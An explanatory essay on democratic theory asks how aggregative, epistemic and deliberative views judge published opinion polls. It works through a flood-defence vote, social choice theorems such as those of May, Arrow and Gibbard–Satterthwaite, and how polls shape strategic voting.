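# Aggregative, epistemic and deliberative theories of democracy and what each implies about published opinion polls

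## What democracy is for, and what a published poll is

An opinion poll uses the answers of a small sample to estimate what a large population thinks. Newspapers and broadcasters in most democracies publish polls throughout election campaigns and, between elections, polls on issues such as taxes, migration and climate policy. Many people believe that publication changes how others vote, and many countries forbid publishing polls for some days before an election. Whether published polls are good for democracy depends partly on what voters, journalists and politicians do after reading them. It also depends on what democracy is for, and political philosophers disagree about that.

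Suppose a town with 40,000 voters floods most winters. Next week the voters will choose between building a flood wall along the river, digging a relief channel through the fields, and moving the riverside houses uphill. Each voter names one scheme and the scheme named most often wins, a method called plurality rule. Today the local newspaper publishes a poll of 1,000 voters in which 38% favour the wall, 34% the channel and 28% relocation. Some supporters of relocation will now vote for the channel because their own scheme looks lost, and others will stay at home. An undecided voter may take the wall's lead as a sign that the wall is sound, and letters to the newspaper may shift from drainage and cost to who is winning. The poll may therefore change the town's decision. Whether it changes the decision for better or worse depends on what makes a decision of this kind good.

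### Three theories

On the aggregative theory, democracy is valuable because it combines citizens' preferences into a decision while weighing each person equally. A preference is a person's ranking of the options by how much they want them, and aggregative theorists usually treat preferences as fixed before the vote. *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (Estlund 1997) quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's postulate that government should give every adult citizen's goals equal value when it settles policy. By this standard, the town decides well if the outcome responds equally to all 40,000 rankings. Whether the wall will hold back the river matters only insofar as people want a wall that does.

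Epistemic theorists hold that democracy is valuable, at least in part, because it tends to find decisions that are correct by a standard independent of the vote. In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) describe this aim as having democracy "track the truth". The truth can be moral as well as technical. In Estlund's example, a progressive income tax might be more just than a flat one, whatever voters think. Epistemic theorists don't require the majority to be infallible. The town decides well if it picks the best scheme, and its procedure is a good one if it picks the best scheme more often than other procedures would.

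For deliberative theorists, democratic decisions are legitimate when they result from a free exchange of reasons among equals. In Joshua Cohen's standard formulation, quoted by Peter in *Deliberative Democracy*, citizens justify the terms of their association "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". Jürgen Habermas's version is demanding, since it counts a law as legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a properly constituted process of discussion. On this account, a lopsided vote for the wall would count for little if the town had not discussed it. The town decides well if the people who want the wall have explained why to the people whose view it will block, listened to the answer, and been open to changing their minds.

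### Results or procedure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* distinguishes two ways of justifying democracy, by its results compared with those of other methods or by values inherent in the method itself. Epistemic theory justifies democracy by its results, while deliberative theory, as its defenders usually state it, justifies it by its procedure. Aggregative theory can use either justification. Douglas Rae defended majority rule by its results. He argued that people who do not know how often they will be in the majority, and have no special attachment to the status quo, can expect to get what they want most often if the majority decides. Peter Singer defended it as a procedure. He argued that people who disagree about how to arrange their common life are each, in a sense, claiming to be dictator over it, and that an equal say is a fair compromise between those claims.

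Publishing a poll doesn't change the voting rule. Each voter still has one ballot, and all ballots are counted alike. Someone who values only this equality therefore has no reason to object to published polls or to favour them. Only people who care about the results, or about more of the procedure than the vote itself, can have such a reason. List and Goodin describe democrats with this broader view of procedure, who want reasoned discussion before the vote and a hearing for the people affected, as well as an honest count.

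Few people ask only for equality at the ballot box, and Estlund argues that they should ask for more. If the choice were only between the wall and the channel, a coin toss would be fair to everyone, so anyone who thinks it a bad way to choose flood defences must want something besides fairness. An aggregative theorist can reply that a coin toss gives both schemes the same chance, however many people want each. Estlund doubts that fairness alone can supply a reason for giving the more popular option the better chance, and he seems right. But the aggregative theorist can add the requirement that decisions respond to preferences. The fit between a decision and what people want then becomes part of what makes the decision good, and a poll might improve or worsen that fit.

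### Preference or judgement

A cross next to the wall can express a preference, "I want the wall", or a judgement, "I believe the wall is the right scheme", which can be true or false. An epistemic theory needs votes to be judgements, at least mostly. *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges* (Schwartzberg 2015) quotes Cohen's 1986 account, which combines an independent standard of correct decisions with a "cognitive" account of voting, meaning that votes express beliefs about what the standard requires. Rousseau concluded from this view of voting that when the opinion contrary to a voter's own prevails, it proves that she was in error about the general will. If votes are preferences, the losing voter has made no error and has only failed to get what she wanted.

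What a voter can learn from a poll therefore depends on whether she votes her preference or her judgement. If she votes her preference, 38% for the wall helps her predict what will win. That may affect how she uses her ballot, but it gives her no reason to want anything different. If she votes her judgement, the figure is also evidence about whether the wall is a good idea, since some of those neighbours may know about rivers. The strength of that evidence depends on where the neighbours got their views, and it is much weaker if they got them from last month's poll. Most voters presumably combine preference and judgement, and we can't distinguish the two from their ballots.

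### Where the theories overlap

The three theories overlap. The best-known argument for the epistemic theory is Condorcet's jury theorem, in which all votes count equally. According to the theorem, if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. List and Goodin point out that with two options, practically all democrats recommend majority rule, some because it is fair and others because the correct option is more likely to win. Their recommendations differ when there are three or more options, as in the flood vote.

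Early deliberative theories aimed at consensus, but contemporary ones accept that people may still disagree after discussion and leave room for a majority vote (Peter 2016, *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy*). Many deliberative theorists also claim that discussion leads to better decisions, a claim that Estlund and Landemore (2018) examine in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*. In an earlier essay, Estlund argues that if discussion is valuable because it gives better reasons more influence, then something independent of the discussion must make those reasons better, and the theory has become an epistemic one. A deliberative theorist can reject this conclusion by valuing discussion for a different reason. For example, a voter might think that neighbours who are about to outvote her owe her an explanation, whether or not explaining leads to a better flood scheme.

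Estlund holds a mixed view. He thinks a democratic procedure has authority if it is fair and if all reasonable citizens could accept that it does better than a random choice and better than the other acceptable procedures. Someone with a mixed view can find that a poll helps by one standard and harms by another, and then has to decide how much weight to give each.

### What pollsters measure

ESOMAR/WAPOR's *Guideline on Opinion Polls and Published Surveys* (2014), written by two international associations of survey researchers, covers all systematic collection of information about people's preferences and behaviour by the statistical methods of social science. It excludes phone-in votes and website polls open to anyone who visits, because the people who feel strongly select themselves. Within that field the kinds of poll differ:

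- In a voting-intention poll, pollsters ask a sample how they would vote. The flood poll is one, although its subject is a policy.
- In an issue poll, they ask what people think about a policy, whether or not anyone will vote on it. Pre-election polls get the most scrutiny but make up only a minority of published surveys.
- In an exit poll, they ask people leaving a polling station how they have just voted.
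- A forecast is a calculation about the result, often with polls among its inputs. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* draws the line clearly: polling gathers new data about what people think, while a forecast is a model that uses such data.

ESOMAR/WAPOR ask readers to treat a pre-election poll as a reflection of opinion on the days of the interviews, since people change their minds, some of them in the voting booth. Exit polls are closer to true predictions because the respondents have already voted. Confusing a poll with a forecast can badly mislead readers. If a forecaster turned the town's 38 to 34 into a 75% chance that the wall wins, a hurried reader could take 75% for the wall's expected share of the vote.

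A sample of 1,000 can stand in for 40,000 voters, or for 40 million, if chance alone decides who is in it. ESRA's *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media* (2026), a statement by the European Survey Research Association, compares this to tossing a coin: ten tosses leave one unsure whether the coin is fair, and many more tosses settle it. The margin of error puts a number on the remaining doubt. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gave a certain answer, the usual margin is

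1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where 1.96 is the multiplier that makes the range wide enough to catch the true share in about 95 samples out of 100. With p at one half and n at 1,000, the square root comes to 0.0158 and the margin to 0.031, or about 3 points either way. To halve it, the pollster would have to interview four times as many people.

In the flood poll, then, the wall's true support probably lies between 35% and 41%. The gap between two options has a wider margin of error than either share, because a respondent who moves from one to the other changes both. The wall leads the channel by 4 points, but the margin on that gap is about 5.3 points, so the lead could easily be chance. The channel leads relocation by 6 points, with a margin of about 4.9. The paper's readers can therefore be fairly confident that relocation is last, but the poll doesn't establish which scheme is first, which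 is probably what the headline will be about.

All of this assumes a random sample and honest answers, which pollsters rarely get in full. ESRA warns journalists against attaching a blanket "approximately 3%" to every figure, because the margin varies between figures. In the same poll, it would be about 7 points for a subgroup of 200 people. In many telephone surveys, fewer than one call in ten now leads to an interview, and many online polls use panels of volunteers, for which there is no standard margin of error. Adding more volunteers may only magnify the bias. ESRA advises assuming that the true uncertainty is larger than the published margin.

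### What publication adds

Conducting a poll and publishing it are separate acts. ESOMAR/WAPOR note that political groups commission some polls privately to plan their strategy. On The Loop's *Opinion polls* page, a collection of articles by political scientists, Anja Durovic writes that democratic governments conduct extensive opinion research and that researchers know little about how governments use it. If the town's newspaper had not published its poll, the construction firm hoping to build the wall might still have paid for its own. A town with a published poll should therefore often be compared with one where a few interested people know the figures and the voters do not. An embargo, a legal ban on publishing polls for a set period before a vote, can create that situation.

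Publishing a poll could affect a democratic decision in at least five ways. Voters may choose a different candidate or option because their favourite looks beaten or the leader looks attractive. They may stay at home if the result seems settled, or turn out if it seems close. They may change their opinion on the question itself. Journalists may report the standings in place of the substance. Orr and Levy (2016) stress this danger in *Regulating Opinion Polling*, writing that predictions can drown out debate. And politicians may change their policies, leaders or tactics. Elias Koch, also in The Loop, finds that opposition parties become more confrontational when they are losing in the polls.

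Philosophers have written little about published polls. In *How democratic are pre-election polls?*, published in Justice Everywhere, the philosopher Viktor Ivanković observed that democratic theorists had taken little interest in such polls and had left political scientists and journalists to judge them. In *Is the publication of exit poll results morally permissible?* (2016), Sønderholm reported that a search for "exit poll" in the philosophy index PhilPapers found one article, which was mainly about something else. The gap has begun to close. *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* (Cerina and Rouméas, 2025) defends detailed machine-learning election polls against objections from privacy, autonomy, tactical voting and manipulation.

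Ivanković starts with three points in favour of pre-election polls. Press freedom seems to protect their publication, they give voters facts that bear on how to vote, and a large gap between the polls and the official result can be a sign that someone has tampered with the count. Press freedom is a reason to allow publication, but it doesn't show whether publishing polls helps the town decide better. The tampering argument works only if the polls are good and the gap is large, so if the channel beat the wall by two points next week, the flood poll would not be evidence of fraud.

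Ivanković argues that if these three points settled the matter, the only question left would be whether polls are accurate. He thinks accuracy is not enough, because accurate polls can still lead people to abandon the option they like best and draw attention away from policy and towards the race. Sønderholm points out that newspaper endorsements and trade union recommendations also influence voters, yet hardly anyone thinks they make an election illegitimate. A critic therefore has to show both that a poll changed votes and that something was wrong with the change. Aggregative, epistemic and deliberative democrats will each look for a different kind of wrong.

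## Aggregative theory: citizens' preferences as inputs to be counted

An aggregative democrat who objects to a published poll has to show that it worsened the fit between what citizens want and what they collectively get. That requires an exact account of what citizens put into a decision and how a voting rule turns it into a result. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, provides one.

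### From rankings to a decision

Each citizen ranks the options, and theorists call the full list of everybody's rankings a profile. An aggregation rule assigns a collective choice to every profile. If the flood town had only two options, the wall and the channel, a ranking would amount to a single vote, which we can write as +1 for the wall and −1 for the channel. For n voters with votes v₁ to vₙ, majority rule is then

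f(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ) = the sign of v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

The wall wins if the sum is positive, the channel wins if it is negative, and zero is a tie.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that a rule is a table with a result for each profile, so two ways of counting that always give the same results are the same rule. Three voters choosing between two options can produce eight profiles, and each profile could lead to the wall, the channel or a tie, which makes 3⁸ or 6,561 possible rules. Most of them are unreasonable, but anyone who defends majority rule has to explain what is wrong with the other 6,560.

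The only inputs to the rule are rankings. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, lists what social choice theorists usually assume about these rankings. The theorists take the voters, the options and the preferences as given. They assume that preferences don't change during the political process and don't depend on which options are available. They also treat preferences as ordinal, so a ranking records the order in which someone likes the options but not how strongly.

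### Three senses of "fixed"

Critics who say that aggregative theorists treat preferences as fixed may mean any of three things:

- Preferences form outside the procedure. People arrive already wanting the wall or the channel, and neither the voting rule nor the range of feasible options made them want it.
- The procedure leaves preferences unchanged. What a voter wants after the count is what she wanted before it.
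- Preferences count whatever the reasons behind them. A hydrologist's vote for the wall weighs as much as the vote of someone who dislikes the man who designed the channel.

The claims about where preferences come from and whether they change are psychological, so evidence could refute them. The claim that preferences count whatever the reasons behind them is a rule about how to treat people. It may be open to moral objections, but evidence about voters' minds could not refute it.

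Both psychological claims are close to true if the procedure consists only of marking and counting ballots, since hardly anyone changes her mind during it. They are doubtful if it also includes the campaign, with its speeches, leaflets and polls. Elster has the whole political process in mind when he criticises the theory. The main theorems assume much less, and one of them requires neither claim.

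### Who holds the view

The label "aggregative" comes largely from critics, and few writers apply it to themselves. Cantin's thesis *Procéduralisme épistémique et légitimité démocratique* (2015), which defends an epistemic view, describes aggregative democracy as merely compiling the preferences people hold at a given moment, with little regard for how they came to hold them. Elster, another critic, admits that he presents his opponents in somewhat stylised form.

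Still, some theorists do hold at least part of the view that critics attack. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs modelled parties as competing for the votes of people whose tastes he took as given. Joseph Schumpeter, whom critics often group with Downs, fits less well because he thought that politicians manufacture the will of the people. Robert Dahl holds part of the view, since his postulate that every citizen's goals deserve equal value covers how to weigh goals but not where they come from. The political scientist William Riker agreed that voting would have to combine preferences to reveal what the people want, but he denied that voting can reveal it.

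Horn (2025) gives the most wholehearted recent defence of the aggregative view in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*. He thinks that few philosophers still hold the view but nearly everyone else does. For him, a vote is correct if the voter followed the rules and her ballot reflects what she wants on the day. She need not be informed, sensible or kind, and she may even want a candidate to win because he will do damage. Horn draws on the philosopher Everett Hall, who proposed as an article of faith that anything a person freely chooses is good, and as good as anyone else's free choice. Horn doesn't promise that democracy will produce good results, and he expects a very democratic country to be unpleasant if its people are cruel.

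Horn therefore holds without reservation that preferences count whatever the reasons behind them. His view doesn't require preferences to be fixed, and he doesn't object to campaigners sending voters 300 pages of argument, as long as the ballots record what the voters want in the end.

### The argument from fairness

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, turned the fairness argument into a theorem about choices between two options. It has four conditions, and Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, gives a rule that breaks each one while satisfying the other three. In the flood town they would look like this:

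- Decisiveness: every possible combination of votes has exactly one result, which may be a tie. The town would break this condition if it adopted both schemes whenever the votes were equal.
- Anonymity: the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote. Counting the mayor's vote twice would break it.
- Neutrality: if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too. Requiring a two-thirds majority for the wall, but not for the channel, would break it.
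- Positive responsiveness: if the wall is winning or tied and someone moves towards it, the wall wins. Requiring unanimity for either scheme would break it, because one convert would rarely make a difference.

May proved that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. Suppose that equal numbers favour the wall and the channel, and that some rule picks the wall. If everyone then switches sides, neutrality requires the rule to pick the channel. But the two sides are still equal in number, so anonymity requires it to pick the wall again. The rule can't do both, so equal numbers must produce a tie. If one person then moves towards the wall, positive responsiveness makes the wall win, and further moves in the same direction keep it winning, so the rule must be majority rule.

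The theorem is a defence of majority rule only if we add the premise that fairness requires all four conditions. Anonymity and decisiveness are hard to dispute, but neutrality is easier to question. Courts rightly favour acquittal over conviction, and a town might reasonably require more than a bare majority before it demolishes people's homes.

The argument depends on only one of the three kinds of fixity, the rule that preferences count whatever the reasons for them. The theorem's only inputs are votes, so it holds whether voters formed their preferences long ago or recently, and whether or not they will soon regret them. A poll that changed 3,000 people's minds overnight would not violate any of the theorem's four conditions.

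### The argument from preference satisfaction

Douglas Rae's argument for majority rule also has an exact version, the Rae–Taylor theorem. It assumes that a voter gains something if the decision matches her preference and nothing if it doesn't, that the gain is the same size for everyone, and that each voter is, in advance, equally likely to prefer either of the two options. Under these assumptions, majority rule gives each voter the highest expected gain.

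With three voters whose preferences are independent, a voter loses under majority rule only if both of the others oppose her. That happens one time in four, so she gets her way 75% of the time. She gets her way 62.5% of the time if any change from the status quo requires unanimity, about 67% if one of the three is a dictator and she doesn't know which, and 50% if a coin toss decides.

The advantage shrinks as the electorate grows. In a town of 40,000 voters who satisfy the same assumptions, majority rule gives each voter about a 50.2% chance of getting her way, which is hardly better than a coin toss. A more robust version of the argument, which doesn't rely on probabilities, is that majority rule leaves the fewest possible people on the losing side, however the town divides. If 24,000 want the wall and 16,000 want the channel, building the wall satisfies 8,000 more people than building the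 channel would.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock also started from given preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they imagined people choosing a decision procedure by adding up two burdens. As a procedure gets closer to unanimity, others can impose less on each person, but everyone spends more time bargaining. The procedure with the smallest total burden would be near majority rule, though not necessarily majority rule itself.

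An argument from preference satisfaction needs preferences to be fixed in all three ways. They have to stay the same over time, or the town may act on a preference that people no longer have when building starts. They have to form independently of the decision, or a government could achieve perfect satisfaction by persuading everyone to want what it already planned to do. And they have to count regardless of the reasons behind them, because under the theorem, satisfying a spiteful preference produces the same gain as satisfying a generous one.

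### Three options and 100 voters

May's theorem covers only two options. May thought that larger choices reduce to a series of pairs. Hansen quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's reply that this works only if the results for the pairs are consistent with one another. Arrow added that with three or more options, plurality rule and adding up ranks also satisfy May's conditions. Several rules are then fair in May's sense, and they can give different results.

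Suppose that 100 voters rank three options, A, B and C, as follows. The options could be the wall, the channel and relocation.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

Under plurality rule, A wins with 40 votes to B's 35 and C's 25, although 60 of the 100 voters rank A last. In two-way votes, B would beat A by 60 to 40 and C by 75 to 25. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, the option that would beat every other in a two-way majority vote. C would also beat A by 60 to 40. B also wins under the Borda count, which here gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, with 135 points to C's 85 and A's 80.

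In *Democracy Defended*, his book-length reply to Riker, Mackie works through a very similar preference profile and remarks that Margaret Thatcher won in such circumstances, so the problem also arises in real elections.

Whether A's victory is a mistake depends on what counts as the input. Robert Goodin and Christian List have shown that if ballots record only first choices, plurality rule has a defence much like May's defence of majority rule. By that standard A wins fairly. If the input is what people want, including their second and third choices, plurality rule has ignored most of it and chosen the option that a majority likes least. The 25 supporters of C could prevent this by voting for B if they knew that C was running third, which they could learn from polls.

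### Cycles, Arrow's theorem and strategic voting

The town can't always choose the Condorcet winner, because there isn't always one. Mackie imagines three scouts deciding how to spend their troop's money. Huebert ranks the options A, B, C; Deuteronomy ranks them B, C, A; and Louis ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each scout's own ranking is consistent.

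In a cycle, whoever sets the order of votes can decide the result. If Louis arranges a vote between A and B first, A wins it and then loses to C, Louis's favourite. Huebert can stop him by voting for B in the first round, even though he prefers A. B then beats C, and Huebert gets his second choice instead of his last.

Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. No rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy all five of his conditions. The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings. The group's ranking must be complete and free of cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too. The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. Finally, there must be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the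 group's.

Two-way majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. Plurality rule never produces a cycle, but it breaks the condition that the ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. If the 25 supporters of C in the 100-voter example came to like B slightly more than C, A's 40 to 35 lead over B would become a 60 to 40 defeat, even though no voter had changed their mind about A and B.

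Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved a related result about strategic voting, which means voting for an option other than one's favourite to get a better result. If a rule accepts all profiles, always picks a single winner, and allows at least three options to win under some profile, then unless it is a dictatorship, some voter will do better at some profile by submitting a false ranking. Elster mentions one way out, drawing a ballot at random and giving that voter her first choice. Nobody gains by lying under that rule, but few towns would want to leave a decision about flood defences to chance.

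Majority rule gives no one a reason to vote against her favourite when there are only two options. A third option creates an opportunity for strategic voting, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a strategic voter would need to know a good deal about other people's preferences and how to exploit them. Under plurality rule the reasoning is simple, so a decent estimate of who is ahead is often enough.

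The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem depends on preferences staying the same while ballots change, because a voter can report a false ranking only if she has a true one that differs from it. If a supporter of C reads a poll and then votes for B, her vote is strategic if she still prefers C and sincere if the poll led her to prefer B, but the ballot looks the same either way.

### Riker, Mackie and the popular will

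In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), Riker concluded from these theorems that voting can't reveal the will of the people. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, he defined populism as the view that the will of the people should be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham 2013) quotes him as saying that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty." Riker thought the only remaining use of elections was to remove officials.

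Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, breaks Riker's argument into steps. Majority preferences may cycle, which lets whoever controls the agenda determine the outcome. Strategic voting is always possible and hides what voters really want. Different voting rules may pick different winners from the same set of voter preferences. Riker concludes that we can't infer voters' preferences from the result, and that even if the result happened to be fair and accurate, we would have no way of knowing.

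Mackie rejects nearly all of this. He argues that cycles are absent or trivial in measurements of real voters' preferences. Older estimates made cycles look common because they assumed that every possible ranking is equally likely, which makes cycles as probable as they can be. With even a slight departure from that assumption, cycles become rarer as the electorate grows. Real people's rankings resemble one another because they live in the same world and want many of the same things. Mackie adds that equal access to the agenda can limit its abuse, that strategic voting tends to push outcomes towards the centre, and that the common voting rules usually give the same result when applied to real preferences.

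There is also a theoretical reason to expect few cycles. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that they can't occur if the options can be arranged on a line, such as from left to right, and every voter likes options less the further they are from her favourite. If the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's favourite is then the Condorcet winner. The 100 voters fit this pattern if B is placed between A and C, because nobody ranks B last. The essay *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* criticises Riker for treating a mere possibility as reality, and cites later research that found political opinion to be roughly one-dimensional.

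The same essay quotes Riker's most sweeping argument, that manipulated results are meaningless, and so are unmanipulated ones, because we can't tell the two apart. Mackie replies that even if any single vote could be manipulated without detection, it doesn't follow that all of them together could be. Riker also overlooks evidence from outside the count. Researchers can ask a sample of voters for their full rankings and compare the answers with the result. Respondents may lie too, but they have less reason to, because their answers don't decide who wins.

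Mackie seems to have the stronger argument about cycles. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule works for every conceivable profile, which leaves open whether there is a popular will in the profile a country actually has. Mackie is less convincing when he plays down disagreement between voting rules, since his own example of Thatcher suggests that plurality rule can go wrong in important elections. But rules can disagree even when voters have a clear collective preference. Of the 100 voters, clear majorities prefer B to each alternative, yet plurality rule doesn't select B.

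Horn makes a more modest reply to Riker. He says a democrat needs only a sensible rule for the decision at hand that counts everyone's choice equally, not a definition of the popular will that suits every occasion. Eight friends choosing a soft drink for a party could use any of several rules and get different drinks, each of them democratically chosen. This reply justifies calling the results democratic, but it does little to help someone who wants to know whether A or B should have won. She will have to say more about which facts about preferences matter.

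### Sour grapes

Elster doubts that the result would be worth having even if a rule combined everyone's preferences perfectly. In *Sour Grapes* (2016 edition), he takes the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour, and asks why the fox's preference should then settle who gets them. The fox loses nothing by his own ranking if someone else eats the grapes, but he has that ranking only because he expected to go without.

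Elster calls such preferences adaptive. If the council has told the riverside families in the flood town for thirty years that nobody will ever pay to move them, they may have stopped wanting to move, and a vote that ranked relocation last would then appear to satisfy their preferences. Elster also describes the reverse case, in which people want something because they can't have it and would stop wanting it if they got it.

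The objection challenges the claim that preferences form outside the procedure and independently of the available options. It seriously weakens the argument from preference satisfaction, because satisfaction is a poor measure of success if people limit their wants to what they expect to get. May's theorem is unaffected because it does not concern satisfaction.

It is harder to say what to do about adaptive preferences. Elster would prefer autonomous preferences, but he admits he can't define them. He can only list some influences that make preferences less autonomous, such as conformity, habit and the love of novelty. Adapting also isn't always a mistake. Someone who stops longing for a career she has no talent for may have become wiser. An official who wanted to discount adaptive preferences would have to separate the wise adjustments from the sad ones, and the families by the river might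 object to his trying.

### The market and the forum

Elster's broader complaint is that social choice theorists confuse the market with the forum, where citizens settle their common affairs. A shopper need not justify buying an ugly coat, because she will be the one wearing it, but a voter helps to choose what happens to other people too, and they may object if her preference rests on spite or prejudice. Elster allows that combining preferences as they stand could stop neighbours from dumping rubbish in one another's gardens, but he doesn't think it can produce justice.

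This objection challenges the rule that preferences count whatever the reasons for them. Those reasons can matter even when nobody is spiteful. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Their agreement rests on a mistake, so it is a bad reason for letting them fight. Voters may also agree on the wall for conflicting reasons, half expecting it to raise house prices and half expecting it to lower them.

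Elster considers that a social choice theorist might grant that some preferences are bad but answer that the only alternative to counting them all is censorship, which power-seekers would abuse. He replies that people can instead discuss their preferences in public and change them. But he concedes that time runs out on every discussion, often soonest on the most important questions, and that a vote must then settle what is left. Discussion can therefore supplement the counting of preferences but never replace it, which puts Elster closer to the aggregative theorists than his criticisms suggest.

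### How strongly people want things

A ranking leaves out the strength of a preference. Suppose the choice is between the wall and the channel. The 24,000 voters who live on high ground slightly prefer the channel because it is cheaper, and each would gain one unit from it. The 16,000 who live near the river would each gain five units from the wall. Majority rule selects the channel, for a total gain of 24,000 units, although the wall would have produced 80,000.

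The Rae–Taylor theorem excludes such cases by assuming that everyone has an equal stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey dropped this assumption and showed that total benefit is then maximised by a weighted majority rule, in which each person's vote counts in proportion to her stake. That rule breaks May's anonymity condition. So when stakes differ, the two main arguments for majority rule support different rules, and an aggregative theorist has to decide whether equal votes matter more than getting people what they want.

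She may avoid the choice by denying that anyone can measure stakes. Arrow held that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning". That seems too strong, since most people can see that a family whose kitchen floods every winter has more at stake than a taxpayer on the hill. A more practical defence is that voters would exaggerate if strong feelings earned them extra votes. Elster notes that trading votes across several issues lets people partly express intensity, though this has drawbacks. A legislator can give way on an issue she hardly cares about in exchange for support on one she cares about more, but a voter in a single referendum has no other issue to trade.

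### Fixity as respect, or as a modelling device

One reply aggregative theorists make to the charge that their view rests on false psychology is that treating preferences as fixed is a way of respecting the people who hold them. Peter Singer and Jeremy Waldron have defended an equal say as a way of respecting each person's point of view when people disagree. An official who asks whether a citizen's preference is good enough to count places his own judgement above hers. Horn uses air conditioning as an example, and warns that if experts are allowed to correct what people want, environmental scientists will soon be correcting the public's wish for cooler public buildings.

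Understood this way, the theory does not claim that minds never change, and sour grapes are no objection to it. But it gives citizens little ground to complain about how anyone acquired her preferences. Horn could perhaps allow more such complaints than he does, because Hall's postulate covers only what a person freely chooses, and a choice that someone brought about by threats or lies is arguably not free. But a theorist who asks which choices are free is inquiring into the causes of preferences, as Elster wanted.

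The other reply is that treating preferences as fixed is a modelling device. To compare plurality rule with the Borda count in the 100-voter example, we have to keep the rankings the same while we change the rule. Otherwise we couldn't tell which of the two had changed the result. An economist can do this without believing that preferences are permanent.

This is a good defence of the theorems, but it limits their use. Suppose that 11 of the 35 people who rank B first read that A is ahead and come to like A best. A now has 51 supporters and would beat B in a two-way vote that it would previously have lost by 60 to 40. Electing A is a mistake by the old rankings but is what the majority wants by the new ones. An aggregative theorist who wants to know whether the news did harm has to decide which rankings to judge by, and she can't use May's theorem or the Rae–Taylor theorem to choose between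 them.

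## How polls change strategic voting and turnout

An aggregative theorist can postpone the choice between old and new preferences by assuming that each voter ranks the options the same way before and after reading a poll. The theorist can then judge the result by those rankings. A poll can still change the result, because some voters will vote differently once they know who is ahead, and others will decide that voting is or isn't worth the trouble.

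### A poll that helps the Condorcet winner

In the 100-voter example, 40 people rank the options A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, B, A, so A wins if everyone votes for their favourite. If a newspaper publishes an accurate poll of first choices before the vote, C's supporters learn that their option is running third. They like A least, and B has a much better chance than C of beating it, so they have good reason to vote for B. If all 25 do so, B wins by 60 to 40.

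B is the Condorcet winner, and the poll has helped it win without changing anyone's preferences. C's supporters also do better, since they get their second choice instead of their last. Only six of them need to switch for B to beat A by 41 votes to 40.

Real voters sometimes fail to unite behind one of two candidates on the same side. In 1970 the conservative James Buckley won a Senate seat in New York with 39% of the vote, against 37% for Richard Ottinger and 24% for Charles Goodell, who were both well to his left. Buckley would have lost if one in twelve Goodell voters had switched to Ottinger.

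### A truthful poll that doesn't help

Now change the example so that B has the fewest first choices.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 13 | B | A | C |
| 12 | B | C | A |

B is still the Condorcet winner. It would beat A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, and nobody ranks it last. But an accurate poll of first choices shows A on 40%, C on 35% and B on 25%. B's supporters conclude that B has no chance and move to their second choices, so A beats C by 53 to 47. A would have won without the poll too, so the poll's only effect is to take votes away from B, the one option that a majority preferred to A.

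If 17 of B's 25 supporters had preferred C to A, the poll would have made C the winner by 52 to 48. That is some improvement, because a majority prefers C to A. When everyone deserts the third option, the winner has to beat the other remaining option head to head. It therefore can't be an option that would lose to both of the others, though it isn't necessarily one that would beat both.

The result also depends on what the pollsters asked. Suppose they had asked about pairs of options and reported that A would beat C by 53 to 47 but lose to B by 60 to 40. C's supporters would then know that C was likely to lose and that B could beat A. If 16 of them joined B's own supporters in voting for B, B would win with 41 votes to A's 40 and C's 19. Both polls are truthful, but only the one about pairs gives voters a reason to unite behind B, and most newspapers publish the other kind.

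### Expectations that come true

Voters who read a poll also guess how everyone else will react to it. In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Myerson and Weber (1993) define a voting equilibrium as a situation in which voters act on their preferences and their beliefs about which candidates are in contention, and the result confirms those beliefs. They show that every election of the kind they study has at least one equilibrium.

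An election may have several possible results, each of which confirms the belief that produced it. In the original 100-voter example, if everyone believes the race is between A and B, C's supporters vote for B, who wins by 60 to 40. If everyone believes it is between A and C, B's supporters vote for C, who wins by 60 to 40. If everyone believes it is between B and C, A's supporters vote for B, who wins by 75 to 25. B can therefore lose, despite being the Condorcet winner, if enough people start out thinking that B has no chance. A published poll gives all the voters the same starting belief, in this case one that leads them to elect B.

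Myerson and Weber found that the winner of a three-candidate race under plurality rule can hold a wide range of positions. Under approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, the winner is at the median of the voters when candidates choose their positions strategically. They also distinguish campaigning to change voters' preferences from campaigning only to change their beliefs about who can win. A party that prints "only we can beat them here" on its leaflets is trying to change those beliefs, and it can cite a favourable poll as evidence.

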